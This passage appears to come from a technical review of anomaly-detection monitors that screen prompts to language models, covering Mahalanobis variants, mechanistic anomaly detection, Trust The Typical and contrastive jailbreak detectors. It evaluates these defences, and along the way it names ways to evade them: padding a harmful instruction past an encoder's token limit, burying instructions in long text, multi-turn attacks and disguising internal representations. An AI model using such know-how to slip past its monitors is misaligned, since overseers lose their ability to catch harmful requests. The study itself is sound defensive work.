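### Several centres and a background

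When the reference set has known groups, the monitor can measure the distance to the nearest group's centre. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave each class c its own mean μ_c and used one covariance for all classes, estimated from the deviations of each vector from its own class mean:

D_c²(x) = (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c), score = min over c of D_c²(x).

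The tax service could use topics such as deductions, deadlines and foreign income as classes. The prompt halfway between two tight clusters would then get a high score. Estimating one shared covariance pools data from all the classes, which matters when each has only a few hundred examples, but it assumes that the examples in every topic are spread in the same way.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the plain score caught 55% of them. They raised this to 96% by perturbing each image slightly to lower its distance and by combining the scores of several layers. They fitted the layer weights to validation samples that included anomalies, although they report that tuning on normal images alone also works. Much of the method's early reputation therefore came from these additions,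 which a simple prompt monitor would not have.

Distance to the class centres works poorly when anomalies and normal inputs look alike in most directions. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tested a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, using the similar images of CIFAR-10 as anomalies. The anomalies were farther from the centre than normal images only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the other directions, the two groups had similar distances, and including these in the total obscured the difference.

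Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance:

RMD_c(x) = D_c²(x) − D₀²(x), score = min over c of RMD_c(x).

Here D₀ uses a single mean and covariance fitted to the whole reference set without class labels. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, this background model and the class model are nearly identical, so their terms cancel. The score therefore comes mostly from directions that separate the classes. Up to constants, it is a likelihood ratio between the background model and the best-fitting class.

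On the CIFAR task, the subtraction raised the AUROC from about 0.75 to 0.81. Ren and colleagues also tested the small text model BERT on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant labelled by intent. The anomalies there are requests outside the assistant's scope, which is close to the tax service's situation. Before fine-tuning, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the intents, it no longer helped, with plain Mahalanobis reaching 0.979 and the relative version 0.976, probably because fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative variation.

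If the whole reference set is a single class, D_c and D₀ are identical, and subtracting one from the other gives every prompt a score of zero. An operator without topic labels would have to cluster the prompts first or fit the background to other text, such as ordinary web pages. Using known harmful prompts as the background gives a contrastive score, but then the monitor is no longer built from normal inputs alone.

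### Vector length

Mahalanobis distance depends on the length of a vector as well as its direction. Müller and Hein investigated why it works well on some image models and badly on others of similar accuracy. In one of the bad cases, SwinV2-B, vector lengths varied far more within and between classes than expected under the fitted Gaussian. Longer vectors therefore got higher anomaly scores, regardless of whether the image was normal. Images of a single colour often produce short vectors, so the detector can mistake them for normal photographs.

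Mahalanobis++ divides each vector φ(x) by its length ‖φ(x)‖ before estimating the means and covariance, and does the same to the vector of every new input. Across 44 models trained for ImageNet, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, this raised the average share of anomalies caught from 57.5% to 65.1%. For SwinV2-B, the share rose from 58% to 73%. SwinV2-B also failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images without normalisation and none with it. A test counted as failed if at least a tenth of its images passed as normal.

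Normalisation improved the score on 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions already had vectors of fairly even length. An operator can check whether the lengths of the reference vectors vary too much by comparing them with the narrow range that the Gaussian formula predicts. All 44 models process images, so the check is worth making separately for a language model.

These results also complicate the comparison between the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores. The nearest-neighbour score, which also normalises the vectors, caught 51% on average, less than either version of Mahalanobis. But on a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, plain Mahalanobis caught only 4.5%, nearest neighbours 53% and Mahalanobis++ 55.5%. Sun and colleagues also used a contrastively trained network when they found a large advantage for nearest neighbours, so some of that advantage may come from how well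 each score suits the lengths of that network's vectors.

### Pooling over tokens

A monitor can use the average hidden state over all tokens instead of the last token's hidden state. If an attacker hides 20 tokens of instructions in a 2,000-token document, those tokens have a direct weight of 1% in the average, so even a large anomaly in them may barely change it.

Averaging can also hide an anomaly that affects every token. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-token sequences. Normal sequences have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while anomalous sequences have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of sequence average to about (0, 0).

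AP-OOD starts from the fact that D² is a sum over directions. For suitable vectors w_j,

D² = Σ_j (w_jᵀ z̄ − w_jᵀ μ)²,

where z̄ is the average of the sequence's token vectors. AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a separate weighted average for each direction:

d² = Σ_j (w_jᵀ Z softmax(β Zᵀ w_j) − w_jᵀ Z̃ softmax(β Z̃ᵀ w_j))².

The columns of Z are the token vectors of the new sequence, and the columns of Z̃ are those of the whole reference set. The softmax gives more weight to tokens that point along w_j, so a few relevant tokens can dominate that direction's average. The constant β controls the strength of this weighting. At β = 0 all tokens count equally, and if there are also as many vectors w_j as dimensions, the formula reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

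Training adjusts the w_j to make the average d² of normal sequences small. Minimising this average alone would shrink every w_j to zero, so the training objective also subtracts the sum of log ‖w_j‖². Training needs no anomalous text, although the method can use some if the operator has it.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on PEGASUS, a model that summarises text, which had been fine-tuned on BBC articles. The anomalies were other news articles, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. With 100,000 normal inputs for fitting and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the average shares caught from the input's token vectors were:

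| Score | All four anomaly collections | CNN and Daily Mail articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours on the average token | 39% | 0.6% |
| Mahalanobis on the average token | 60% | 8% |
| AP-OOD | 95% | 87% |

The gain was largest on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are the most similar to the BBC's. English-to-French translation was much harder. AP-OOD caught 25% of anomalies using the input vectors, compared with 20% for Mahalanobis, and 30% using the vectors the model computed while writing its translation.

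Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work. A small service would also have far fewer training examples than AP-OOD used here. The tax service's 5,000 questions are a twentieth as many. The anomalies were whole texts from another source, so the test doesn't show how well the method finds a short harmful passage inside an otherwise normal prompt.

### Unusual processing of ordinary inputs

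An input can look ordinary while the model handles it in an unusual way. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, proposed looking for such cases, which it called mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) In the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there, but in a new case the model might predict the same picture because a thief has tampered with the cameras.

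ARC wanted to explain why the model normally predicts a visible diamond, then check whether that explanation still holds for each new input. It had no adequate definition of an explanation at the time. A distance score on hidden states is a cruder substitute, and it assumes that a different internal process produces vectors far from the normal ones.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this assumption on models with two known ways of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. The training answers were correct when the prompt named a character from one group, such as Alice, and followed an unreliable rule of thumb when it named one from another group, such as Bob. The rule sometimes gave the right answer.

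The detectors were trained only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names. They were then tested on separating Alice-like from Bob-like prompts in the hardest quarter, which used twelve new names of each kind. Earlier versions of the experiment had used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting an unfamiliar name. With more names, the Mahalanobis score on Mistral improved only on modular addition, and often did much worse on the other collections.

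The researchers compared several inputs to the score. Besides hidden states, they used attribution, an estimate of how much the model's answer would change if each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) gave its average output. They also estimated how much such changes would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answers. Average AUROCs were:

| Input to the score | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
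|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Hidden states | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effect on a probe | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Effect on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |

Two detectors that did not use distances did worse on Mistral. One measured how far the answer shifted when the prompt was rephrased and scored 0.506. The other, a probe trained to recognise common misconceptions, scored 0.642. The best result, 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, came from a detector that also used the unlabelled test prompts as a batch. Because it needs that batch, an operator could use it to review past traffic but not to stop an anomaly the first time it appears.

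Detection worked even when it could not have relied on a wrong answer. On questions where the correct answer and the rule of thumb agreed, the Mahalanobis score on Mistral's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.790 where they differed.

The averages combine near-perfect results with failures. On Llama, the mean AUROC over all detectors was 0.89 to 0.97 for each of the five kinds of arithmetic, but 0.41 to 0.53 for the five other subjects. In three of these other subjects, Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for city populations and sentiment, but most detectors still performed near chance.

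Detectors on Mistral failed on sentiment, with a mean of 0.488, and on science questions, with a mean of 0.524. In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and over 99% were "false" in the hard set, so even the normal test questions were unlike the reference set. This imbalance alone does not explain the failure, because detectors on Mistral averaged 0.909 on the population questions, which were equally imbalanced.

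Changing the distance formula would probably not have helped much. Across collections and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis score and the local outlier factor on hidden states correlated at 0.97. Both tended to succeed where the average hidden states for the two groups of names were far apart relative to their spread. Attribution gave more independent results, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where hidden states failed. Simply combining it with hidden states did not improve results.

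Johnston and colleagues conclude that an operator needs to test a detector on a task close to its intended use, since success on one task did little to predict success on another. Their experiments gave the models no incentive to hide the difference between their two modes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites several studies in which adversaries disguised a model's internal representations to evade this kind of detector.

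## Whether unusual inputs are unsafe inputs

A distance score measures how unusual a prompt is, but the operator of a safety monitor wants to know whether it is harmful. Using the score for that purpose depends on three premises:

1. Harmful prompts differ from normal ones.
2. The chosen vectors preserve the difference.
3. The reference set covers what normal users send.

The monitor misses harmful prompts if they resemble normal ones or if the vectors don't encode the difference. It also raises false alarms on harmless prompts of kinds missing from the reference set.

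### A hard case for each premise

Suppose a customer asks the tax service, "How do I keep my rental income off my return?" The question's topic, length and vocabulary match those of many stored questions, and only its intent is unusual. People who want to get past the monitor can choose such wording.

Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts have to depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. That is plausible for a jailbreak, which has to get around a refusal, but a harmful request needs no unusual wording if the model will answer it anyway. They also show that the embeddings of 10,000 harmless instructions form the ring that the Gaussian formula predicts in 1,024 dimensions. This result covers only harmless prompts, and harmful ones could lie on the same ring.

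Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, who built a benchmark of unusual failures for testing monitors, write that many safety failures occur in situations developers did not foresee. But most unusual inputs may still be harmless, like the bitcoin question, even if most failures involve unusual inputs.

An attack can also differ from normal text in a way that barely shows in the vectors. Ganguly and colleagues tested their monitor on hh-rlhf, an Anthropic collection in which people picked the better of two replies from a model. They used the chosen replies as the reference set and the rejected ones as anomalies. Every method they tried did about as well as guessing, because the two kinds of reply had a cosine similarity above 0.95. They blame the reference data, since many of the chosen replies contain profanity too. An attacker could get a similar result against kNNGuard's standard encoder by placing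 a harmful instruction after the first 256 tokens, where it doesn't affect the embedding.

The premise about coverage fails when a harmless customer does something new, such as writing in Swahili or pasting in a spreadsheet. The prompt's vector is correctly far from those of the stored questions, but the difference has nothing to do with harm. The operator can add similar examples to the reference set, but only after noticing that they are missing.

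### How Trust The Typical works

The strongest case for treating unusual prompts as unsafe comes from Trust The Typical (T3), a monitor by Ganguly and colleagues. It extends a method that *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) introduced for detecting unusual and AI-generated images. T3 replaces the single distance with four statistics.

T3 draws a ball around each reference vector, extending to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It does the same for each new vector, but uses the k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the same batch.

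| Statistic | Value for a new prompt | Depends on the batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies inside any reference ball, otherwise 0 | No |
| Density | Number of reference balls containing the prompt, divided by k times the number of reference vectors | No |
| Recall | Share of reference vectors inside the prompt's own ball | Yes |
| Coverage | 1 if the prompt's own ball contains any reference vector, otherwise 0 | Yes |

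Precision and recall mean something different here than they do as measures of a monitor's performance. Precision is 1 exactly when density is above zero, and coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above zero, so precision and coverage are coarser, yes-or-no versions of density and recall.

T3 computes the four statistics with three encoders, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. To learn which combinations are normal, it splits the reference set in half at random and compares one half with the other. It then fits either a Gaussian mixture, which describes the normal combinations as a sum of bell curves, or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of them. A prompt gets a high anomaly score if its 12 numbers fit the model poorly.

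A prompt that arrives alone has no batch, so T3 can't compute its recall or coverage. Adding normal prompts to make up a batch doesn't help. Coverage is 0 only when the k vectors nearest to the prompt, counting batch and reference vectors together, all come from the batch. Suppose k is 5 and the batch is as large as the set of reference vectors. Each of the five vectors nearest to a normal prompt is then equally likely to come from either group. All five come from the batch one time in 32, so coverage is 1 about 97% of the time.

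In a region where harmful prompts are ten times as dense as normal ones, a prompt has a coverage of 1 only about 38% of the time if the whole batch is harmful, which is a strong signal. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, that share returns to about 97%.

Recall and coverage can't detect a lone attack in an otherwise normal batch, such as the first attack of its kind. Its distances to the batch vectors and to the reference vectors follow the same distribution, so both statistics behave as they would for a normal prompt, however far away the attack lies. They can reveal a cluster of similar anomalies, which is useful for reviewing past traffic or spotting a flood of near-identical attacks.

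### What the tests found

T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with 1,000 reference prompts instead of the full set of roughly 40,000. The set may have been less clean than the paper's main text states, because an appendix lists hh-rlhf as a source alongside the three instruction collections. If the set did include hh-rlhf, T3 probably treated some toxic text as normal.

Ganguly and colleagues compared T3 with distance and uncertainty methods adapted from image research, with guard models, and with the moderation services of OpenAI and Perspective API. Their main measure was FPR@95, which they define in the usual way as the false-alarm rate at 95% recall. The printed values better fit the reverse definition, the share of harmful prompts missed when 95% of safe prompts are accepted. In a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, FPR@95 was 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out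 of 250. In another test it was 22.17%, which matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones.

The values therefore most likely give the share of harmful prompts missed at a 5% false-alarm rate. If so, T3 missed 2.0% of the offensive posts in OffensEval, and Perspective API's 52% is also a share of posts missed. The table uses this reading and gives the range for T3's two versions.

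| Benchmark | T3: AUROC | T3: harmful inputs missed | Lowest share missed by a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989–0.994 | 2.0–2.5% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | 0.987–0.991 | 3.5–3.7% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| CivilComments | 0.925–0.968 | 17.2–20.8% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | 0.958–0.968 | 15.8–17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759–0.862 | 45.4–53.6% | 66.9% (Llama Guard 3) |
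| HarmBench | 0.758–0.810 | 58.5–67.0% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
| XSTest | 0.580–0.679 | 81.4–87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

The top three rows are collections of online posts and comments, and the rest consist mainly of requests to a model. PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 are guard models.

The paper reports a 37-fold reduction in FPR@95 over the best baseline on OffensEval, but that figure compares T3 with the guard model DuoGuard, which scored 75.2%. Perspective API and PolyGuard scored 51.7% and 53.2% in the same table, so the reduction over the best baseline is about 26-fold. OffensEval is also the most favourable of the six toxicity benchmarks. On the other five, the better version of T3 ranged from slightly worse than Perspective API, on CivilComments, to about six times better than PolyGuard, on the hate-speech collection HatEval.

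T3 was much weaker on direct requests. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its better version caught 41.5% of the HarmBench prompts, compared with 64% for Llama Guard 3. On XSTest, which contrasts safe questions with similar unsafe ones, T3 caught 12% to 19%, while random flagging would have caught 5%. T3 did better on AdvBench, but those prompts may share the narrow sentence template that Llorente-Saguer described, and T3 could have been responding to the template.

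Simpler scores often ranked direct harmful requests as less anomalous than safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues tested plain nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances on six collections of such requests. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC below 0.5 on four of them, and the Mahalanobis score on five. On MaliciousInstruct, a random harmful request had a larger Mahalanobis distance than a random safe prompt only 22% of the time. The harmful requests may be short and general, while the safe instructions include odd tasks and long pasted passages.

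The harmful prompts were closer to the reference set than new safe prompts were, which is the opposite of the pattern the monitor relies on. The vectors still contain a usable difference, because reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.22 to 0.78. But an operator without harmful examples would have no reason to reverse it.

Two further experiments suggest that the OffensEval result depends on the details of the test. Removing recall and coverage raised the share of harmful inputs missed in four tests from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. These higher figures are a better guide for an operator who screens prompts one at a time. A separate deployment test found that T3 added 1.5–6% to generation time on batches of 32 requests, but did not measure T3's accuracy.

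The researchers also repeated the toxicity tests with encoders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and T3 missed 28% to 41% of the OffensEval posts. A larger encoder evidently doesn't always preserve the relevant difference better.

### Harm or genre

Even the best results don't show that T3 detects harm, because the harmful and safe texts on OffensEval also differed in genre. A detector that couldn't recognise offensive language but flagged 98% of all posts and 5% of all instructions would match T3's result. It would also flag nearly every harmless post that a customer pasted in for translation.

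OffensEval also includes inoffensive posts, and scoring them would be a simple way to test what T3 detects. If T3 flagged them about as often as the offensive posts, it would be detecting genre rather than offensiveness. The current comparison also puts Perspective API at a disadvantage, because a toxicity scorer gains little from a difference in genre.

The tests of specialised subjects have the same weakness. With its general reference set, T3 had an AUROC of 0.997 to 0.998 on prompts that violated human-resources policies. But the safe prompts in this test were general instructions, so a detector that flagged every question about human resources would have done just as well. The test is therefore weak evidence for Ganguly and colleagues' conclusion that harmful content leaves a consistent geometric trace across subjects. Distance scores are good at recognising a change of topic. Nearly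 every method performed well when the reference set contained only mathematics and the anomalies were about subjects such as cooking or philosophy.

The SVM version of T3 had AUROCs between 0.977 and 0.982 across 14 languages on one collection of toxic prompts. The researchers don't describe a matching set of harmless prompts in each language, so we can't tell from this test how often T3 would flag an innocent question in Korean or Polish. In a third test, on WildGuardMix, the researchers counted every prompt written in an adversarial style as harmful, even those that annotators had labelled harmless, which rewards a monitor for reacting to style.

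The jailbreak method HILL puts harmful requests in ordinary words by rewriting them as questions from a student, along the lines of "I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction." T3 caught 44 of 46 such prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is evidence that polite wording is not enough to hide a request. But the safe prompts came from Dolly, a general collection of instructions, and the test apparently included no harmless student questions for comparison. Because one rewriting method produced all the attacks, T3 may have detected that method's phrasing rather than the harmful content.

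The best-matched test used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse because they touch on sensitive subjects. T3 used 3,500 of these prompts as its reference set and was tested on separating 1,500 others from 600 toxic prompts in the same benchmark. It had an AUROC of 0.911 to 0.934 and caught 75% to 78% of the toxic prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 85% for Llama Guard 3. This is the best evidence that distance can track harm when the genre changes little. But it required thousands of sensitive but harmless examples, and the tax service has only ordinary tax questions. Toxic prompts also made up 29% of the test, so the batch statistics may have helped more than they would in real traffic.

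### The "wrong questions" objection

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise the method itself, so a better benchmark would not address their objection. They argue that a distance score measures whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, whereas an out-of-distribution detector should determine whether the input came from a different distribution. Distance does not settle this, because inputs from the training distribution can have unusual features and inputs from a different one can have familiar features.

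Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For an input x,

p(anomalous | x) / p(normal | x) = [p(x | anomalous) / p(x | normal)] × [p(anomalous) / p(normal)].

A density or distance estimated from normal data describes only p(x | normal). It doesn't determine the likelihood ratio between anomalous and normal inputs unless the designer also makes an assumption about how anomalies are distributed, as Sun and colleagues did for the nearest-neighbour score.

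Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which a worse model of the normal data detects anomalies better. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, anomalies follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model that describes the normal data perfectly scores each point by its distance from 0, so −2 and 2 get the same score, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred on −100 gives higher scores to points farther to the right, and its AUROC is about 0.92.

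They found the same conflict in an image classifier. They fitted a Mahalanobis model to the features of ImageNet photographs, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, much as shrinkage does. As they did so, the model fitted normal photographs less well but became steadily better at detecting photographs of unfamiliar classes. An operator who chooses the amount of shrinkage by its fit to normal prompts may therefore choose a poor detector.

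Their experiments also distinguish two ways a distance score can fail. The simpler is that the network's features don't capture the difference between normal and anomalous inputs. They trained a small network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

More often, the features contain the difference, but irrelevant variation masks it in the distance. For four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues computed principal components from normal and anomalous photographs together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number worked best on the test anomalies. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But in one network, the best components for detecting unfamiliar classes made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife. An operator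 who has only normal data can't know which directions to keep. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which tries to remove irrelevant directions using normal data alone, gave little or no improvement on the more accurate networks.

Larger models reduced the problem without removing it. The researchers trained a linear classifier on labelled normal and anomalous features to estimate how well any feature-based method could do. Even with the largest image model they tested, the classifier's AUROC on unfamiliar ImageNet classes was below 0.95.

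Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but that is too strong, because that last estimate comes from a linear classifier. Defenders of distance scores could reply that a nearest-neighbour score could separate groups that no linear boundary can.

The evidence on distance also comes entirely from images. The one language experiment used a BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, not a monitor fine-tuned on prompts, and it relied on the model's uncertainty about its answer rather than on distance. A classifier with three classes can discard most of the information in its input, while a language model probably retains more because it has to predict text on any subject. But the operator still wouldn't know which directions matter, and the extra information may add irrelevant ones.

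Ganguly and colleagues would answer that their method measures typicality rather than density. Li and colleagues argue that typicality also depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. In a high-dimensional Gaussian centred on zero, the centre point's length is highly atypical, but its average coordinate, zero, is typical. T3's 12 statistics are such a choice, and they worked far better for offensive posts than for the questions in XSTest.

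In practice, an operator doesn't need to know which distribution a prompt came from. A flag only has to pick out prompts that deserve a second check, perhaps by a guard model. Using a distance score this way is reasonable if harmful prompts are overrepresented among the flagged ones. The operator has to test that on traffic of the same genre, with harmful examples of the kind the service expects.

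Harmful examples could also supply the missing part of Bayes' rule, but only for harms that resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

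## Adding knowledge of known harms

An operator who has collected some harmful prompts can use them without turning the monitor into an ordinary classifier. The operator can compute a contrastive score, which subtracts the distance to a set of known attacks from the distance to the normal reference set, or keep a guard model for known harms and add an anomaly score to its output. The two designs differ most on inputs unlike any stored example. A contrastive score tends not to flag these inputs, while adding an anomaly score makes a flag more likely.

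### Subtracting the distance to known attacks

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, began with JailDAM, a detector that uses no harmful examples and protects models that accept images as well as text. JailDAM trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on harmless inputs and treats a large rebuilding error as a sign of attack.

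JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.913 when the harmless test inputs came from the same collection as its training data. The AUROC fell to 0.706 when the researchers added harmless plain text instructions and harmless questions about medical images. The average error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so the medical questions looked slightly more anomalous than the attacks.

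A contrastive score is meant to prevent such false alarms:

s(x) = distance to the normal set − distance to the harmful set.

Suppose the tax service stores a set of known jailbreaks next to its customers' questions. With invented distances for three prompts, the scores would be:

| Prompt | Distance to normal set | Distance to harmful set | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bitcoin question | 0.46 | 1.10 | −0.64 |
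| A jailbreak similar to a stored one | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| A new attack unlike anything stored | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The plain distance, with its threshold of 0.38, flags all three. A contrastive score with a threshold of 0.2 flags only the familiar jailbreak, so it removes the false alarm on the bitcoin question but misses the new attack.

The density estimate from nearest neighbours explains why the subtraction can work. If r_normal and r_harmful are the distances to the k-th nearest vector in each set, and the sets are equally large, then

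log [p(x | harmful) / p(x | normal)] ≈ d (log r_normal − log r_harmful).

Distance to normal data alone is not enough to compute the likelihood ratio between harmful and normal inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the true ratio gives the highest possible recall at any given false-alarm rate. Hua and colleagues present their scores as approximations to this ratio.

The approximation is loose because the contrastive score uses the difference between the distances rather than between their logarithms, and the two can rank inputs differently. An input at distances 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.1, and one at 1.2 and 1.0 scores 0.2. Using logarithms reverses the order, since the ratio of the distances is 2 for the first input and 1.2 for the second. The lemma also applies only to harmful inputs from the distribution that the stored attacks represent.

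Subtracting a second distance doesn't always help. In preliminary tests, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance did worse than the plain distance.

### How MCD and KCD work

Hua and colleagues built two versions of their detector, Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) and K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD). Both use the last token's hidden state at one layer of the model they protect.

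The researchers chose the layer using 100 pairs of prompts with similar wording but different intent. For example, one pair consists of a question about how to snipe the best deals on a shopping site and a question about how to snipe a person there. They ranked the layers by how cleanly each one separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones. Middle layers, such as layers 14 to 16 of 32 in the model LLaVA, did best.

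A small network then projects the hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in LLaVA, down to 256. Its training minimises

L = L_dataset + 5 L_sep.

L_dataset pulls together inputs from the same collection and pushes inputs from different collections apart until they are a set distance from each other. L_sep is max(0, m − ‖μ_harmless − μ_harmful‖), which penalises the network while the centres of the harmless and harmful inputs are less than m apart. The projection should therefore suppress variation in topic and style that would otherwise dominate the distance. But neither term rewards the network for preserving a direction in which only a future attack would look unusual.

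MCD fits a separate Gaussian to each collection, with shrinkage. Its score is the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any harmless collection minus the smallest to any harmful one. KCD scales the projected vectors to length 1, and its score is the distance to the 50th nearest harmless example minus the distance to the 50th nearest harmful one. KCD adds about 4% to the time LLaVA takes to read an input, and MCD adds about 5.5%. Both can stop a request before the model writes anything.

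### Tests on unseen attacks

The training data contained 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful inputs. The test used 1,000 harmless inputs from three other collections and 900 harmful ones. Of the harmful test inputs, 150 came from a collection also used in training, but their attack type, FigStep, was held out of the training data. FigStep puts the harmful request inside a picture. The other 750 harmful inputs came from collections not used in training.

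The results for MCD and KCD are averages over 20 training runs, at one of the best layers in each model:

| Detector | Model | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | Separate encoder | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a second, harmful autoencoder | Separate encoder | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| KCD | LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD | LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
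| KCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.961 | 96.3% | 18.7% |
| MCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| KCD | InternVL3 | 0.926 | 97.5% | 15.5% |
| MCD | InternVL3 | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |

The two JailDAM rows are the clearest evidence for the contrastive idea because both versions use the same embeddings. The second version trains one autoencoder on harmless inputs and another on harmful ones, then takes the difference between their errors. This raised recall by 23 points and slightly lowered the false-alarm rate.

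MCD and KCD also benefit from better vectors and from the projection. The projection raised MCD's AUROC from 0.950 to 0.986 on LLaVA and from 0.810 to 0.950 on InternVL3. Since the projection learns from labels, some of the detection comes from a trained classifier rather than from distance. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe trained on the same hidden states and labels, so the results do not establish that the contrastive distances add anything to such a probe.

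False-alarm rates of 10% to 24% are far too high for blocking requests. Hua and colleagues chose the thresholds to balance recall against false alarms, and suggest that an operator could recalibrate them to keep the rate below 1%. They do not report recall at that setting. If the scores for harmful and harmless inputs followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.986 would correspond to a recall of about 78% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The operator would also need calibration data from the traffic being monitored. Hua and colleagues set their thresholds using the training datasets, but their harmless test inputs came from other datasets.

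The results also varied between training runs. KCD's false-alarm rate on LLaVA had a standard deviation of 6 points and was 1.7% in the best run. The researchers suspect that 2,000 examples are too few to train a projection with about a million parameters.

The detector was weaker against attacks spread over several innocent-looking messages. With no examples of this kind, it recognised only 11.2% of them on LLaVA. Performance rose steeply with 5 to 10 examples. An operator can therefore respond quickly to a new attack, but has to discover it some other way first. The examples and the test attacks came from the same collection, so adapting to a more varied family of attacks may require more examples.

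### Inputs far from both sets

An input far from both sets can get the same contrastive score as one close to both. With normalised vectors, an input at right angles to every stored example is √2, or about 1.41, from both sets and scores zero, as does an input 0.3 from both. KCD therefore flags both inputs or neither, depending on which side of zero the threshold lies, even though the first is much less familiar. The vote over kNNGuard's labelled bank also doesn't account for how unfamiliar an input is.

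An input's unfamiliarity can even push its MCD score towards harmless. Suppose an input lies 6 units from both centres in a direction where harmless inputs have a standard deviation of 2 and harmful ones a standard deviation of 1. Its Mahalanobis distance is 3 from the harmless centre and 6 from the harmful one, so its score is −3, which points towards harmless. This could happen regularly, because harmless collections are often more varied than collections of attacks.

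Hua and colleagues intend inputs far from the known attacks to pass, because many of them are harmless. An operator who also wants to catch new attacks could keep the plain distance as a separate test and flag any input that exceeds either threshold. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the two together flag at most 1% of normal inputs. However, the plain distance test would again flag some of the unfamiliar but harmless inputs that pass when the subtraction is used alone.

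### Adding an anomaly score to a guard model

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested the alternative, in which a guard model checks for known harms and an anomaly score covers the rest. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Testing a monitor on unforeseen failures is difficult because developers have already trained existing guard models on most known failures, so the researchers trained their own on a restricted set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of that set.

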